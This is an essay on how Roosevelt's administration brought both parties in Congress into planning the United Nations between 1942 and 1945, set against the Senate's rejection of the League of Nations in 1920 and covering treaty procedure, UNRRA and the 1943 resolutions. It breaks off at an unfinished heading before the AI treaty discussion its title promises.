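# How the United Nations Charter won bipartisan support in Congress, 1942 to 1945, and what an AI treaty would need

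## How the Senate approves treaties, and why it rejected the League of Nations

The United Nations Charter is the founding treaty of the United Nations. Delegates of fifty countries signed it in San Francisco on 26 June 1945, in the last months of the Second World War, and the United States Senate approved it on 28 July. The vote was 89 to 2, according to the reference site American Foreign Relations. Twenty-five years earlier, the Senate had rejected a similar commitment to the League of Nations, the international organization created after the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson had done more than anyone to promote the League. Its founding document, the Covenant, was the first part of the Treaty of Versailles, the peace treaty with Germany. On 19 March 1920, senators voted 49 to 35 in favor of the treaty, but it failed, and the United States never joined the League.

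The Senate rejected the League of Nations treaty in 1920 even though a majority voted for it, because the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. The same rule applied in 1945, and it would apply now to an international agreement on artificial intelligence if a president submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. Between 1942 and 1945, Franklin Roosevelt's administration changed how early it brought legislators into the preparations and which party they came from.

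### From signature to ratification

The president ratifies treaties, though people often say the Senate does. The Senate gives its advice and consent, the approval a president must have before ratifying. *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001), a Congressional Research Service study written for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, finds that the framers of the Constitution probably wanted senators to advise during negotiations as well. Presidents stopped regularly consulting the Senate during negotiations within several years, and since then it has mostly judged finished texts.

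The president controls the negotiation and signing of a treaty, but must send it to the Senate before it can take effect. Presidents have sometimes waited a long time to do this, and occasionally have never done it. The Senate's presiding officer then refers the treaty to the Foreign Relations Committee, whatever its subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), a short guide to the current procedure, the committee can report a treaty to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without recommendation, or it can decline to act. Unlike bills, treaties don't expire when a two-year Congress ends, and some have stayed with the committee for many years.

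If the committee reports the treaty, the full Senate first considers its text, which senators may amend much as they would a bill. An amendment changes the treaty itself, so the other parties must agree to it, and with dozens of parties that can mean reopening the whole negotiation. The Senate then considers the resolution of ratification, a separate document stating that the Senate advises and consents to the treaty. Senators can attach reservations to this resolution. A reservation changes or limits what the United States accepts under the treaty without changing the text, but the other parties must still accept it. Senators can also add understandings, which interpret a provision without altering it, and declarations of the Senate's opinion. Often the Senate agrees unanimously to skip the text and go directly to the resolution.

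Amendments and reservations need only a simple majority, but the final vote on the resolution, including any conditions senators have attached, needs two-thirds. A simple majority can therefore attach conditions that turn senators against a treaty that needs their votes to pass. The requirement is two-thirds of the senators present and voting, so the number of votes needed depends on attendance. It is 67 when all 100 senators vote. In 1920 and 1945, when the Senate had 96 members, it would have been 64 with full attendance.

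If the Senate approves a treaty, it returns the treaty to the president, who may ratify it, try to renegotiate it, or drop it if the Senate's conditions are unacceptable. Some treaties then need implementing legislation, a law passed by both chambers that gives a treaty effect inside the United States. These are usually treaties that call for spending or create crimes. The need for legislation gives the House of Representatives a say that it doesn't have under the treaty clause.

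Presidents can also avoid the two-thirds rule by making an executive agreement, an international agreement that they do not submit to the Senate as a treaty. Other countries regard it as no less binding than a treaty. One kind, the congressional-executive agreement, needs approval by ordinary majorities in both chambers, like a law. Congress used that form in 1945 for American membership of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

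According to the 2001 Congressional Research Service study, senators usually see a treaty only after the president's negotiators have signed it, when the practical choice is to accept it whole or block it. This problem is worst for treaties among many countries, since each clause may have been agreed to in exchange for another. One remedy is for the president to consult senators before or during the negotiations, but Wilson did little of this.

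### A peace commission without senators

Republicans won control of the Senate in the elections of November 1918, as Annenberg Classroom's *Senate Rejects Treaty of Versailles* recounts. Wilson, a Democrat, sailed for the Paris peace conference soon afterwards. His five-member commission included no senators and only one Republican, Henry White, whom the magazine American Heritage describes as a minor figure. By contrast, President William McKinley had put three senators on the commission that negotiated peace with Spain in 1898.

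Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts was the obvious senator for Wilson to take to the Paris peace conference. He was the Republican leader and would chair the Foreign Relations Committee when the treaty reached it. He and Wilson detested each other, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles*. But Wilson could have consulted Lodge without taking him, and the U.S. Senate Historical Office faults Wilson for failing to consult the key lawmakers of the Republican Senate, Lodge above all.

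Wilson had an early warning of the consequences in March 1919, while the conference was still meeting. Lodge collected the signatures of 39 senators on a statement known as the round robin, an old name for a petition with many signers. Philip Grant's *Great Plains Senators and the League of Nations* reprints part of it. The signers wanted the nations of the world to unite for peace and disarmament, but they would not accept the League "in the form now proposed". They also wanted to settle peace terms with Germany first and consider the League separately afterward.

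The statement had no legal force, but it mattered because 33 senators could defeat a treaty with all 96 voting, and Lodge had 39 signatures. The signers had not ruled out a League entirely. Most of their objections concerned its form and its connection to the peace treaty, and both were still open to negotiation in March. Wilson kept the League and the peace treaty together, so a senator who disliked the Covenant would have to vote against peace with Germany to reject it.

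The treaty was ready for signature on 28 June 1919. The fullest exchange between Wilson and the committee came more than seven weeks later, on 19 August, when he received sixteen of its members at the White House. The transcript, the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Treaty of Peace with Germany* (1919), lists among them Lodge and Warren Harding, who would succeed Wilson as president. By then Wilson could explain the text to the senators but could not change it without going back to the other governments. Harding evidently preferred to include senators in the negotiations, and he appointed Lodge and the Democratic senator Oscar Underwood as delegates to the naval disarmament conference of 1921 and 1922.

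### The Lodge reservations

In early September 1919 the committee's majority recommended 45 amendments and four reservations. Wilson had already insisted that the Senate accept the treaty without either. By the November vote, Lodge had replaced the committee's proposals with fourteen reservations, which did not change the treaty's text.

The most important reservation concerned Article X of the Covenant, in which League members promised to protect one another's territory and independence against attack. Critics thought this would let the League commit American soldiers to a war that Congress had not approved. Senator Thomas Sterling of South Dakota called the obligation un-American. Under Lodge's reservation, the United States assumed no duty to defend any other country with its forces or resources unless Congress ordered it in that particular case. His resolution of ratification, printed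 in *The Senate and the League of Nations* (Lodge, 1919), also provided that American ratification would not take effect until at least three of the four principal Allied powers had accepted the reservations in an exchange of notes.

Wilson rejected the reservations and urged Senate Democrats to vote against Lodge's version of the treaty. He had suffered a disabling stroke that autumn, shortly after breaking off a speaking tour in support of the treaty, but most Senate Democrats were still loyal to him. Teaching American History's *Wilson's Failure?* regards his appeal as a large part of the reason Lodge's version lost.

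The Senate voted three times on 19 November 1919. Lodge's resolution, with the reservations, failed by 39 to 55. *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, a newspaper report from the time in Utah Digital Newspapers, describes several hours of maneuvering in which Democrats tried to win over the "mild reservationists", Republicans who would have accepted weaker conditions. A second vote then failed by 41 to 51. Finally, Underwood's motion to approve the treaty without conditions lost by 38 to 53, according to Voteview's database of congressional roll calls (*66th Congress > Senate > Vote 139*).

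The first of these results came from an alliance between two groups that disagreed about the League. About a dozen senators, the "irreconcilables", opposed it in any form. Wilson's supporters wanted the League but refused the reservations, so they joined the irreconcilables in voting against Lodge's version. Grant traces this among the ten senators from the Great Plains, who split five to five. The five opponents were three Wilson loyalists, including Gilbert Hitchcock of Nebraska, who led the Democrats in the debate, and two irreconcilables, George Norris of Nebraska and Asle Gronna of North Dakota. Hitchcock thought the League would spare the country from militarism, but Gronna thought it was an autocracy that would drag Americans into every member's wars. Wilson's supporters voted for the unconditional treaty, but supporters of Lodge's reservations joined the irreconcilables to defeat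 it.

### Seven votes short

Senate leaders did not want to negotiate a separate peace with Germany. According to Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight*, a conference of both parties met in January 1920 to look for a compromise. The Senate then reopened the treaty.

On 15 March the Senate adopted a revised version of the Article X reservation by 56 to 26, according to Voteview's *66th Congress > Senate > Vote 237*. The reservation needed only a simple majority but won slightly more than two-thirds of those voting, which suggests that the treaty had little chance of approval on Wilson's terms. The treaty itself did not necessarily have two-thirds support, since a senator could vote to weaken the American commitment and then vote against the treaty.

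The last vote came four days later, on the treaty with fifteen reservations. Many Democrats now broke with Wilson, among them Robert Owen of Oklahoma, who had once praised the League as a blessing from God. The vote was 49 in favor and 35 against, seven short of the 56 needed for a two-thirds majority.

| Date | Question | For | Against | Needed | Short by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 1919 | With the Lodge reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 | 24 |
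| 19 November 1919 | Second attempt with reservations | 41 | 51 | 62 | 21 |
| 19 November 1919 | Without conditions | 38 | 53 | 61 | 23 |
| 19 March 1920 | With fifteen reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 | 7 |

Some accounts reverse the final count. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, for instance, gives it as 35 to 49, although most of the senators voting were in favor.

If seven of the 35 opponents had switched sides, the treaty would have passed 56 to 28. If there were about a dozen irreconcilables and all of them voted no, the other 23 or so opponents were largely Democrats still following Wilson. He therefore probably had the votes for membership with reservations and chose not to use them. Whether the United States would then have joined is less certain, because Wilson could still have refused to ratify a treaty with conditions he disliked, and the Allies would have had to accept the reservations.

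It is hard to say how much the absence of senators in Paris contributed to this defeat. The Congressional Research Service study reports that people came to regard it as one of the reasons, and that modest claim is probably right. A seat for Lodge would not have converted Norris, who objected, among other things, that countries tied to the British Empire would hold six votes in the League to America's one. Grant divides the blame between a president who would not concede even a few legitimate objections and Republicans who were too partisan. Later administrations could not plan around bad luck like the personal quarrel and the stroke, but they could decide whom to consult and when. Roosevelt had particular reason to think about this, because he had run for vice president in 1920 as a supporter of the League and lost, and as president he saw the Senate reject membership of the World Court,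 the League's judicial counterpart, in January 1935.

### The mistakes Roosevelt wanted to avoid

Roosevelt described his own approach to Congress on 1 March 1945, after meeting Winston Churchill and Joseph Stalin at Yalta and eight weeks before the San Francisco conference opened. The speech, Roosevelt (1945), in *Report to Congress on the Crimea Conference*, was partly an appeal for votes, and its account of how well the administration had consulted the Senate deserves some caution for that reason. He did not mention Wilson in making these points, and he used the word "mistake" only for the first of them, but the others answer complaints that senators had made in 1919:

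- Leaving the organization until the fighting was over. Roosevelt said that the Allies were not repeating "the mistake of waiting until the end of the war" to build the machinery of peace.
- Presenting the Senate with a finished text. Its representatives, he said, had been "kept continuously advised" of the government's program for the new organization.
- Sending a delegation from one party. Both chambers would have members at San Francisco, with as many Republican senators as Democratic ones.
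- Letting the peace become one leader's personal cause. It could not, he told Congress, be "the work of one man, or one party, or one nation".

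## Legislators join the postwar planning, 1942 to 1943

Roosevelt's administration began bringing members of Congress into its postwar planning in 1942, three years before the UN Charter was completed. That February the State Department set up a confidential Advisory Committee on Postwar Foreign Policy, whose subcommittees of officials and outside experts prepared options for the president. Sumner Welles, the under secretary of state, led much of the work. He thought Wilson had been wrong to refuse to consult Congress, and Republicans above all, while planning the League, so he wanted legislators from both parties and both chambers to take part. Two senators joined in the early summer of 1942, and two more senators and two representatives followed.

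| Legislator | Party and state | Position | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Tom Connally | Democrat, Texas | Chairman, Foreign Relations Committee | Early summer 1942 |
| Senator Warren Austin | Republican, Vermont | Leading Republican supporter of commitments abroad | Early summer 1942 |
| Senator Walter George | Democrat, Georgia | Former chairman, Foreign Relations Committee | Later |
| Senator Elbert Thomas | Democrat, Utah | Supporter of Roosevelt's foreign policy | Later |
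| Representative Sol Bloom | Democrat, New York | Chairman, House Foreign Affairs Committee | Later |
| Representative Charles Eaton | Republican, New Jersey | Senior Republican, House Foreign Affairs Committee | Later |

Including Bloom and Eaton made sense because the House would have to vote on any money or legislation a new organization needed.

At least three of the six already agreed with the administration. Connally had backed Wilson's foreign policy as a young congressman, and Thomas had consistently backed Roosevelt's. Austin opposed Roosevelt's domestic program but was an internationalist, the period's term for a supporter of binding American commitments abroad. Isolationists, who opposed such commitments, had no obvious spokesman in the group. It did not include Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, a Republican who had voted against most of Roosevelt's foreign policy before the attack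 on Pearl Harbor.

### What the six saw and what they could change

Myron Taylor, a former head of U.S. Steel who sat on the committee, summarized its work for Roosevelt in the summer of 1943 in *Mr. Myron C. Taylor to President Roosevelt*. His summary covered much more than the design of a new League. The planners had discussed whether to break up Germany, what to do with colonies and mandated territories, whether to found a world bank, and how an international organization might enforce its decisions. Wilson had negotiated similar questions in Paris with no senators in his delegation.

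They also discussed who would decide to send American troops, the question that had done the most damage in 1919. Under Lodge's reservation to Article X, Congress would have decided in each case. Taylor thought an organization could not work on those terms. It might be powerless if each country judged for itself what force to supply when trouble came, so members had to settle their contributions in advance. Taylor expected critics to object that this would surrender American sovereignty, and argued that making such a treaty was itself an exercise of sovereignty.

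The legislators had much less influence over the text. A smaller group under Welles wrote the first draft constitution for the new organization, and its known members were all officials or outside experts. Welles wanted the draft to be as complete as possible before it went to the larger subcommittee on political problems, so that the subcommittee would not rewrite it. None of the committees could bind the president, and Roosevelt had told Welles to bring him several solutions to each problem to choose from.

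The planners changed their minds during these discussions. Welles favored an organization built partly on regional councils, but by the summer of 1943, according to Taylor, the committees had agreed that regional bodies must not be its foundation. It is unclear how much the legislators contributed to this change, and they were not always available. The committees postponed their last meeting of the summer until September because the congressional members were "occupied", a word Taylor put in quotation marks to show skepticism.

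Secrecy also limited how much the six could help the administration. The committee had agreed from the start to keep its meetings secret, partly because the war was going badly and Welles wanted to announce the planning when confidence was higher. Connally and Austin could warn the State Department about what the Senate would not accept, but they were not supposed to discuss the plans, so they could hardly use them to win over other senators.

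### The Senate after the 1942 elections

Republicans gained seats in both chambers in November 1942. By March 1944 they were twelve seats short of controlling the Senate, according to *A Feudin’ Son of Tennessee*, a chapter of the diary of Senate reporter Allen Drury, published by Baen. They therefore held 37 of the 96 seats, enough to defeat a treaty without a single Democrat, even with every senator voting. If all 59 other senators supported a treaty, the administration would still need five Republicans to reach the two-thirds majority of 64.

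It could not count on all 59. Robert Reynolds of North Carolina, for example, was an isolationist Democrat. Drury thought the Republicans had just as many mavericks and doubted that twelve more seats would give them real control of the votes. The party totals are therefore a poor guide to how a particular treaty would fare, except that one with only Democratic support would fail.

The Foreign Relations Committee was a poor guide to the full Senate. Its 23 members in 1943 were fifteen Democrats, seven Republicans and one independent. Republicans held fewer than a third of its seats but nearly two-fifths of the Senate's. The committee's Democrats could report a treaty favorably without any Republican votes, but the full Senate could still reject it.

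Relations between Roosevelt and Congress were also bad on almost everything except foreign policy. In *Record of the 78th Congress*, a press review of the year, Boeckel (1943) found sharp differences on every major domestic policy. Congress ended several of Roosevelt's New Deal agencies by refusing to fund them. In June it overrode his veto of an anti-strike bill sponsored by Connally, who was then helping to plan the peace. But in the same session, according to Boeckel, Congress renewed military aid to the Allies and the president's power to make trade agreements by the largest majorities those laws had ever received. Both chambers also passed non-binding resolutions in favor of a postwar organization.

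This contrast gave Roosevelt a reason to keep foreign policy apart from his other quarrels, and it probably helps explain why he said so little in public about the organization his officials were designing. He had already been cautious before the election, however. In August 1941, when he and Churchill wrote the Atlantic Charter, a joint statement of aims, he refused to let it endorse an international organization. A few weeks earlier, he had let Welles call for a new association of nations in a speech. The New York Times praised it, but William Randolph Hearst's newspapers accused Welles of wanting to abolish the navy and join another League. If Roosevelt had published a detailed plan in 1943, Republicans would have had a text to campaign against in 1944, before he knew which parts they might accept.

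The planners argued for moving faster. They thought isolationism had declined mostly because of the war and might recover once the fighting stopped. Taylor wanted the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China to make a short pact at once. Roosevelt would then ask the Senate to approve it urgently, in the hope of keeping it out of party politics in the coming election year. Taylor thought a declaration of American opinion would not be enough, because other governments remembered the League and did not know whether the Senate would accept any commitment. Roosevelt did not send the Senate such a pact. The first postwar organization Congress had to consider was a relief agency.

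### The relief agreement of 1943

The United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, or UNRRA, was to bring food, clothing, shelter and medical help to people in countries the Allies freed from occupation. "United Nations" then meant the countries at war with Germany, Italy and Japan, as the organization of that name did not yet exist. The United States eventually supplied about 70 percent of the aid.

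The administration put forward a draft agreement for the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA) on 10 June 1943, and the State Department printed it in its public bulletin two days later. Some members of the House had seen a version in confidence. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, testified about it to the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, which Sol Bloom chaired. The committee printed his testimony and the confidential draft together as *Foreign Relief and Rehabilitation* (1943). The administration meant to join UNRRA by executive agreement, without asking for the Senate's consent.

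Vandenberg protested that this bypassed the Senate. The agreement would involve the country in a very large program of spending abroad, and UNRRA was one of the first of several planned international bodies. If the president could join it on his own authority, senators had reason to wonder whether he would try the same with an organization to keep the peace.

The protest came early enough to change the agreement. In the five months between the draft's publication and its signing, the State Department negotiated with a subcommittee of the Foreign Relations Committee. Vandenberg, Connally and Theodore Green, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed amendments. The department added them to the agreement, and the senators approved the final draft. Connally, the committee's chairman, sought changes even though he had been part of the administration's own planning for a year.

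The two sides also agreed that the administration would ask both chambers to pass a joint resolution on UNRRA instead of submitting it as a treaty. A joint resolution has the force of law and needs only ordinary majorities and the president's signature. The administration avoided the two-thirds Senate vote required for a treaty, and in exchange it accepted a full debate in Congress and gave the House an equal say.

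### Signature first, Congress second

Representatives of 44 nations signed the agreement in Washington on 9 November 1943. It took effect for each country on signature unless that country specified otherwise. Fourteen governments, including those of Mexico, Chile, India and Iran, made their signatures subject to ratification or legislative approval, but the United States did not. *The UNRRA Agreement and Congress* (1944), an editorial comment published by the American Society of International Law, called this "perhaps curious", given what the Constitution requires for treaties. American officials took care not to call the agreement a treaty, but the British government presented it to Parliament in December and published it in its official Treaty Series as *Agreement for United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration* (UK Foreign Office, 1943).

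The United States had legally joined UNRRA before either chamber voted. But it could do little without Congress, because UNRRA's governing council could only recommend how much each member should contribute, and Congress decided whether to pay. The House Foreign Affairs Committee began hearings on the joint resolution in December.

The Senate debated it on 16 February 1944. Robert Taft, an Ohio Republican, remarked that another senator seemed to be describing something new, an "executive-congressional agreement". Taft reasoned that if such agreements existed, there must be some commitments that a president could not make alone but could make with the approval of both chambers. Lawyers later called these congressional-executive agreements. There was precedent for them, since the United States had joined the International Labour Organization in 1934 under a joint resolution that the Senate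 passed unanimously. The jurist Manley Hudson argued that a unanimous vote satisfied the two-thirds rule anyway, according to *The UNRRA Agreement and Congress*. That argument would not apply to a resolution that passed narrowly.

Congress attached conditions to its approval, as it could by simple majority:

- The president had to report to Congress every quarter on spending and operations, under a clause quoted in U.S. Government's *4th Report to Congress on United States Participation in Operations of UNRRA* (1945). The fourth of these reports covered the period to 30 June 1945.
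- Section 7 contained a reservation about the agency's purpose. Connally told the Senate that "we tie all this organization's activities down to relief only", which left out the rehabilitation in its name.
- Section 8, in Connally's account, restricted the whole of UNRRA and not only the American contribution. An American law could not by itself bind the 43 other signatories, but they had reason to respect the wishes of the country paying most of the bill.

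Vandenberg had first objected to the president's use of an executive agreement, but he helped write the terms of this one, defended it in the Senate, and voted for American participation. He told the Senate that he supported the resolution on the theory that "we have tied down Dean Acheson", who represented the United States in UNRRA, and also UNRRA's director general, Herbert Lehman.

### The votes of March 1944

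The House and Senate had passed different versions of the resolution, so a conference of members from both chambers wrote a common text. The Senate adopted it on 21 March 1944 by 47 to 9 (Voteview, *78th Congress > Senate > Vote 164*), and the House followed the next day by 287 to 57 (Voteview, *78th Congress > House > Vote 113*). Roosevelt signed it on 28 March.

The 47 senators in favor made up about 84 percent of those voting, far more than the two-thirds a treaty would have needed, which was 38 votes at that day's attendance. But 40 of the 96 senators did not vote, and 47 is less than a majority of the whole Senate. The result was a good sign for cooperation with other countries, but a weak guide to how a treaty on collective security would do with nearly everyone present. Feeding liberated countries was also easier to support than promising to defend them.

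Some Republicans wanted the United States to join international organizations only by treaty, not by joint resolution. Chapman Revercomb of West Virginia proposed such a rule. It failed, and Vandenberg voted against it, according to *Arthur Vandenberg*, a post on the history blog Fascinating Politics that dates the proposal to 1943. If Vandenberg's objection to UNRRA had been purely constitutional, he should have supported Revercomb. He seems to have cared more about senators seeing a text in time to change it and Congress controlling the money.

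### What each side learned

The State Department learned its lesson about drafts without much trouble, because senators saw the UNRRA text while officials could still alter it. Vandenberg, who had led the protest, then spoke for the revised text. If the administration had signed the June draft unchanged, he could have made the same objections during the debate on funding, when the department would have had to go back to 43 governments to satisfy him. Consulting legislators through the advisory committee had not prevented the quarrel, because those legislators mostly agreed with the officials and Vandenberg had never been among them.

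Senators learned that they could get an agreement changed without first defeating it. In return, they accepted that the United States could join some international organizations without a treaty, and that the House would vote on joining them. Both sides would have avoided part of the argument if they had settled the agreement's form at the start. Because the administration had chosen the form by itself, its first dispute with the Senate over a postwar organization was about the Senate's powers, and even senators who favored relief might object on that issue.

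The compromise covered only UNRRA, and members of Congress drew different conclusions from it. Another chapter of the diary published by Baen records that Abe Murdock, a Utah Democrat, told Drury he favored a federal law to settle when an agreement had to be a treaty. United Press' *House voice on peace demanded by Bloom* (1944) reports that Bloom went much further in April 1944, asking both parties to support approving all treaties and agreements, including the peace treaty, by simple majorities of both chambers. This would have ended both the Senate's special role and the two-thirds rule. Senators had little reason to agree, and the president had little to gain by pressing them when he needed their votes for a new organization.

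Senators outside the planning committee had not yet seen a draft plan for that organization either. On 22 March 1944, the day after the Senate's vote on UNRRA, Secretary of State Cordell Hull met the Foreign Relations Committee in private. In the diary published by Baen, Drury dismissed the meeting as another attempt to make a foreign policy out of words. He thought the administration was deliberately withholding whatever policy it had.

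## The Fulbright and Connally resolutions, 1943

While the State Department's planners met in secret, four senators tried to get the Senate to take a public position. They wanted it to pass a resolution of principle, a non-binding statement of a chamber's opinion before there is any text to approve. Each chamber adopted one in the autumn of 1943, but neither resolution was much like the four senators' original plan.

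### Four senators and an international force

On 16 March 1943, Joseph Ball, a Minnesota Republican, took fifteen minutes of a debate on exempting farm workers from the draft to introduce a resolution. His cosponsors were Harold Burton of Ohio, also a Republican, and the Democrats Carl Hatch of New Mexico and Lister Hill of Alabama. Their four initials gave it the nickname B2H2. Ball would support Roosevelt for re-election the following year. Bennett Clark of Missouri agreed to let Ball speak, but warned that he would cut off any general debate on postwar policy.

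Under the resolution, printed in the Congressional Record (1943), the Senate would advise the United States to call the Allies together and form an organization "with specific and limited authority". It would have five functions:

- coordinating its members' military and economic resources for the war
- running temporary administrations in territory taken from the Axis
- providing relief and economic help in member countries and occupied territory
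- settling disputes between nations peacefully
- maintaining a United Nations military force and using it immediately against any future aggressor.

Members would promise not to seek territory, and the organization could later admit other countries and take on further limited functions.

The last function was the hardest for the Senate to accept. B2H2 went further than Article X of the League Covenant because the organization would have its own force and use it at once, which seems to leave no time for Congress to vote on each case.

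Ball gave the Senate two main reasons to act during the war. First, the Allies knew that the Senate could reject any treaty, as it had 23 years earlier, and they could not plan around American membership until they knew what senators thought. Ball wanted the Senate to use its power over treaties positively this time. Second, a common enemy was holding the Allies together, and once the war ended, economic rivalry, nationalism and problems at home would divide them.

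Roosevelt was less enthusiastic about the plan. When the four senators showed him their text, he told them to leave some of it out, according to Papers Past's *U.S. and World*, a Washington cable in a New Zealand newspaper. Four countries were doing most of the fighting, and Roosevelt thought it unwise to call a conference of all thirty Allies, which would also be too large for efficient military planning.

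The cable also quoted Glen Perry of the New York Sun, who expected a pitched battle in the Senate. He said the internationalists didn't mind, because they thought any text the die-hard isolationists could accept would be too weak to be useful. He also wrote that the resolution needed a two-thirds majority to achieve its purpose. A simple majority was enough to pass it, but if B2H2 had passed with 55 percent of the vote, the Allies would have learned that a treaty on the same lines would probably fail.

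That risk probably helps explain why Tom Connally's Foreign Relations Committee did nothing with B2H2 for six months. A defeat or a narrow win would have done more harm than no vote, and the president was not pressing for a vote. Connally also disliked the idea of an international police force. During the 1944 campaign, he said he feared it would lead to "denationalization", according to a newspaper report reprinted in *America at war! (1941–)*.

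The columnist Walter Lippmann had a different objection. His article appeared in the Washington Post on the morning of Ball's speech, and Alexander Wiley, a Wisconsin Republican, had it printed in the Congressional Record. Lippmann agreed with the four senators that the president could not negotiate confidently without knowing what the Senate would accept. But he thought a general resolution would settle little, because senators would later argue about whether the actual treaty matched its terms. He thought it would be more useful to find a group of senators whom the president could consult throughout the negotiations and two-thirds of the Senate would trust. He did not think the Foreign Relations Committee could be that group. Its members rose by seniority, and in his view too many of its Republicans were still defending their prewar mistakes.

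### One sentence from a freshman

J. William Fulbright, an Arkansas Democrat in his first term in the House, offered Congress much less to disagree about. His one-sentence resolution stated that Congress favored "appropriate international machinery with power adequate to establish and maintain" a just and lasting peace, and American participation in that machinery. Fulbright did not propose a conference or a date, or mention an international force.

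The House Foreign Affairs Committee, made up of fourteen Democrats and eleven Republicans, unanimously approved Fulbright's one-sentence resolution in June. Time's *Postwar Catalyst* described him as a 38-year-old former Rhodes scholar and university president whom many of his colleagues did not know. When reporters asked how long the sentence had taken him to write, he said fifteen years. His mail ran ten to one in favor of the resolution.

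Time magazine wrote that the resolution was probably as specific as Congress could be while so much about the postwar world was uncertain. It was a concurrent resolution, which both chambers adopt but which does not go to the president or have the force of law. The House planned to vote in September, after its summer break. Before then, Republicans had to decide their party's position.

### Republicans at Mackinac Island

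Harrison Spangler, the chairman of the Republican National Committee, had appointed a 49-member Post-War Advisory Council in June. It included 24 governors, 12 representatives, five senators and several party officials. Spangler chose people who held elected or party office, which left out Wendell Willkie, the party's presidential candidate in 1940 and its best-known internationalist. He also left out Ball and Burton. The five senators were Arthur Vandenberg, Warren Austin, Robert Taft, Charles McNary of Oregon, who led the Senate Republicans, and Albert Hawkes of New Jersey. Austin was the only committed internationalist among them, and none of the representatives had favored intervention before Pearl Harbor.

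In early September, 43 of the members met on Mackinac Island in Michigan (Time, *Dewey at Mackinac*). Spangler wanted to avoid fights and had a draft prepared that would offend nobody. Thomas Dewey, the governor of New York, made this harder on 5 September (Benedict, *Dewey and foreign policy*). People had generally regarded Dewey as something of an isolationist before Pearl Harbor, but he now told reporters that a postwar alliance with Britain was likely and would be in the American interest, and that he hoped Russia and China might join it. Taft called this "a fool thing to do".

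Reporters asked Dewey whether such an alliance would compromise American sovereignty. He said it would not, because countries had to live together by making treaties and joining groups of nations. Myron Taylor made a similar argument to Roosevelt that summer, and Connally would use it in the Senate in October.

Vandenberg and Taft did much to find wording that both wings could accept. The council endorsed responsible American participation in a postwar "cooperative organization among sovereign nations" to prevent military aggression and secure permanent peace. The party used the same formula in its 1944 platform, according to a report in *America at war! (1941–)*.

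The word "sovereign" allowed the two wings to support the same sentence for different reasons. Former isolationists took it to rule out a world government, or a world army with authority over the American one. Internationalists gave up little by accepting it, since the League had also been made up of sovereign states and, in Dewey's view, a country used its sovereignty whenever it signed a treaty. The declaration also left open whether the United States would be obliged to fight when the organization called for it. Isolationists could read it as leaving that choice to Congress, and internationalists as allowing a firm promise in advance.

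Vandenberg promoted the result as the "Mackinac Charter". According to Time, he hoped that Americans of every party would support it and that it would take partisan bitterness out of foreign policy. The charter also let Republicans in Congress who wanted to support an international organization point to their own party's position, two weeks before the House voted on Fulbright's resolution.

### The House votes

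The House passed the resolution on 21 September with the words "through its constitutional processes" added to the text the committee had approved in June. The phrase describes how the United States would take part in the new machinery, and it appears in the final text reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *House Resolution Calling For An International Peace Organization* (1943).

These words suited members who favored cooperation but did not want to give the president unlimited authority. Everett Dirksen of Illinois, a member of the Mackinac council, had asked for a plain statement of several aims. His list, quoted in Fascinating Politics' *The Fulbright and Connally Resolutions*, included the use of constitutional processes, the protection of national interests, and a strong army and navy. Dirksen supported the resolution but complained that its language obscured what Congress intended.

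The addition did not satisfy Frederick Smith, an Ohio Republican, who argued that the House had no business voting on the matter because the Constitution gave the power to make treaties to the president and the Senate. In his view, a member who wanted the peace made constitutionally should vote no. Smith also thought that "machinery with power" could only mean an international police force with American participation.

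"Constitutional processes" was also ambiguous. A senator would naturally take it to mean the two-thirds vote on a treaty, but a representative could take it to mean a joint resolution, in which the House had an equal vote.

The House adopted the resolution by 360 to 29. Fascinating Politics, which draws on the Congressional Record, gives this count, as does a British official cable from the same night, printed in *Great Majority* (Wairarapa Times-Age, 1943). Some newspapers printed 300 to 29, including New Zealand's Dominion in *U.S.A. and World Peace* (1943), probably because of a transmission error.

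The 29 opponents were 26 Republicans and three Democrats. They included Jessie Sumner of Illinois, William Lemke of North Dakota, and Harold Knutson of Minnesota, who had voted against war with Germany in 1917. Two of the Republican opponents, Roy Woodruff of Michigan and Daniel Reed of New York, were members of the Mackinac council, so the declaration had not united even the people appointed to write it. According to the New York newspaper PM, many of those who voted yes were still isolationists and did so reluctantly, because public opinion had become too strong to resist.

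### The Senate committee under pressure

The Senate could have adopted Fulbright's sentence and made it the opinion of the whole Congress, but Connally announced that his committee would not act on it or any other postwar resolution. Ball replied that if the committee did not act within a reasonable time, perhaps thirty days, he would attach the resolution to another bill and force a vote. According to Time's *The Awakening*, newspapers attacked the committee and its members found piles of angry letters on their desks.

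The committee gave way and agreed to act. By 30 September, however, a subcommittee had shelved Fulbright's text and decided to write its own, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Post-War Policy* (1943). Connally and several other leading senators still wanted to hear from the Allies first. The American, British and Soviet foreign ministers were about to meet in Moscow, and some senators thought the United States should not state its intentions until Britain and Russia had made theirs clearer.

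In March, Ball had argued the opposite, that the Allies could not settle their plans until the Senate had spoken. Connally's colleagues wanted the Allies to speak first. If the Senate and the Allies had kept waiting for each other, neither would have made a statement. The senators may also have disliked letting the House write their opinion on a subject the Constitution gave to the Senate.

The subcommittee had eight members. Connally chaired it, and the other Democrats were Walter George, Elbert Thomas, Guy Gillette of Iowa and Alben Barkley of Kentucky, the majority leader. The remaining members were two Republicans, Vandenberg and Wallace White of Maine, and Robert La Follette Jr. of Wisconsin, from the small Progressive Party. None of the four B2H2 senators was a member. Connally, George and Thomas had been helping the State Department with its secret planning since 1942.

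The subcommittee had twelve proposals to consider. Harley Kilgore of West Virginia wanted a convention to write a constitution for an international government. La Follette had proposed planning for a legislative union of the Americas. Wiley wanted a council through which the president and the Senate could discuss foreign relations, which was close to what Lippmann had recommended. Vandenberg and White had their own resolution, which called for cooperation between sovereign nations, "due constitutional process" and respect for American interests. The subcommittee's text resembled theirs much more than it resembled B2H2.

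### "Authority", "power" and "sovereign"

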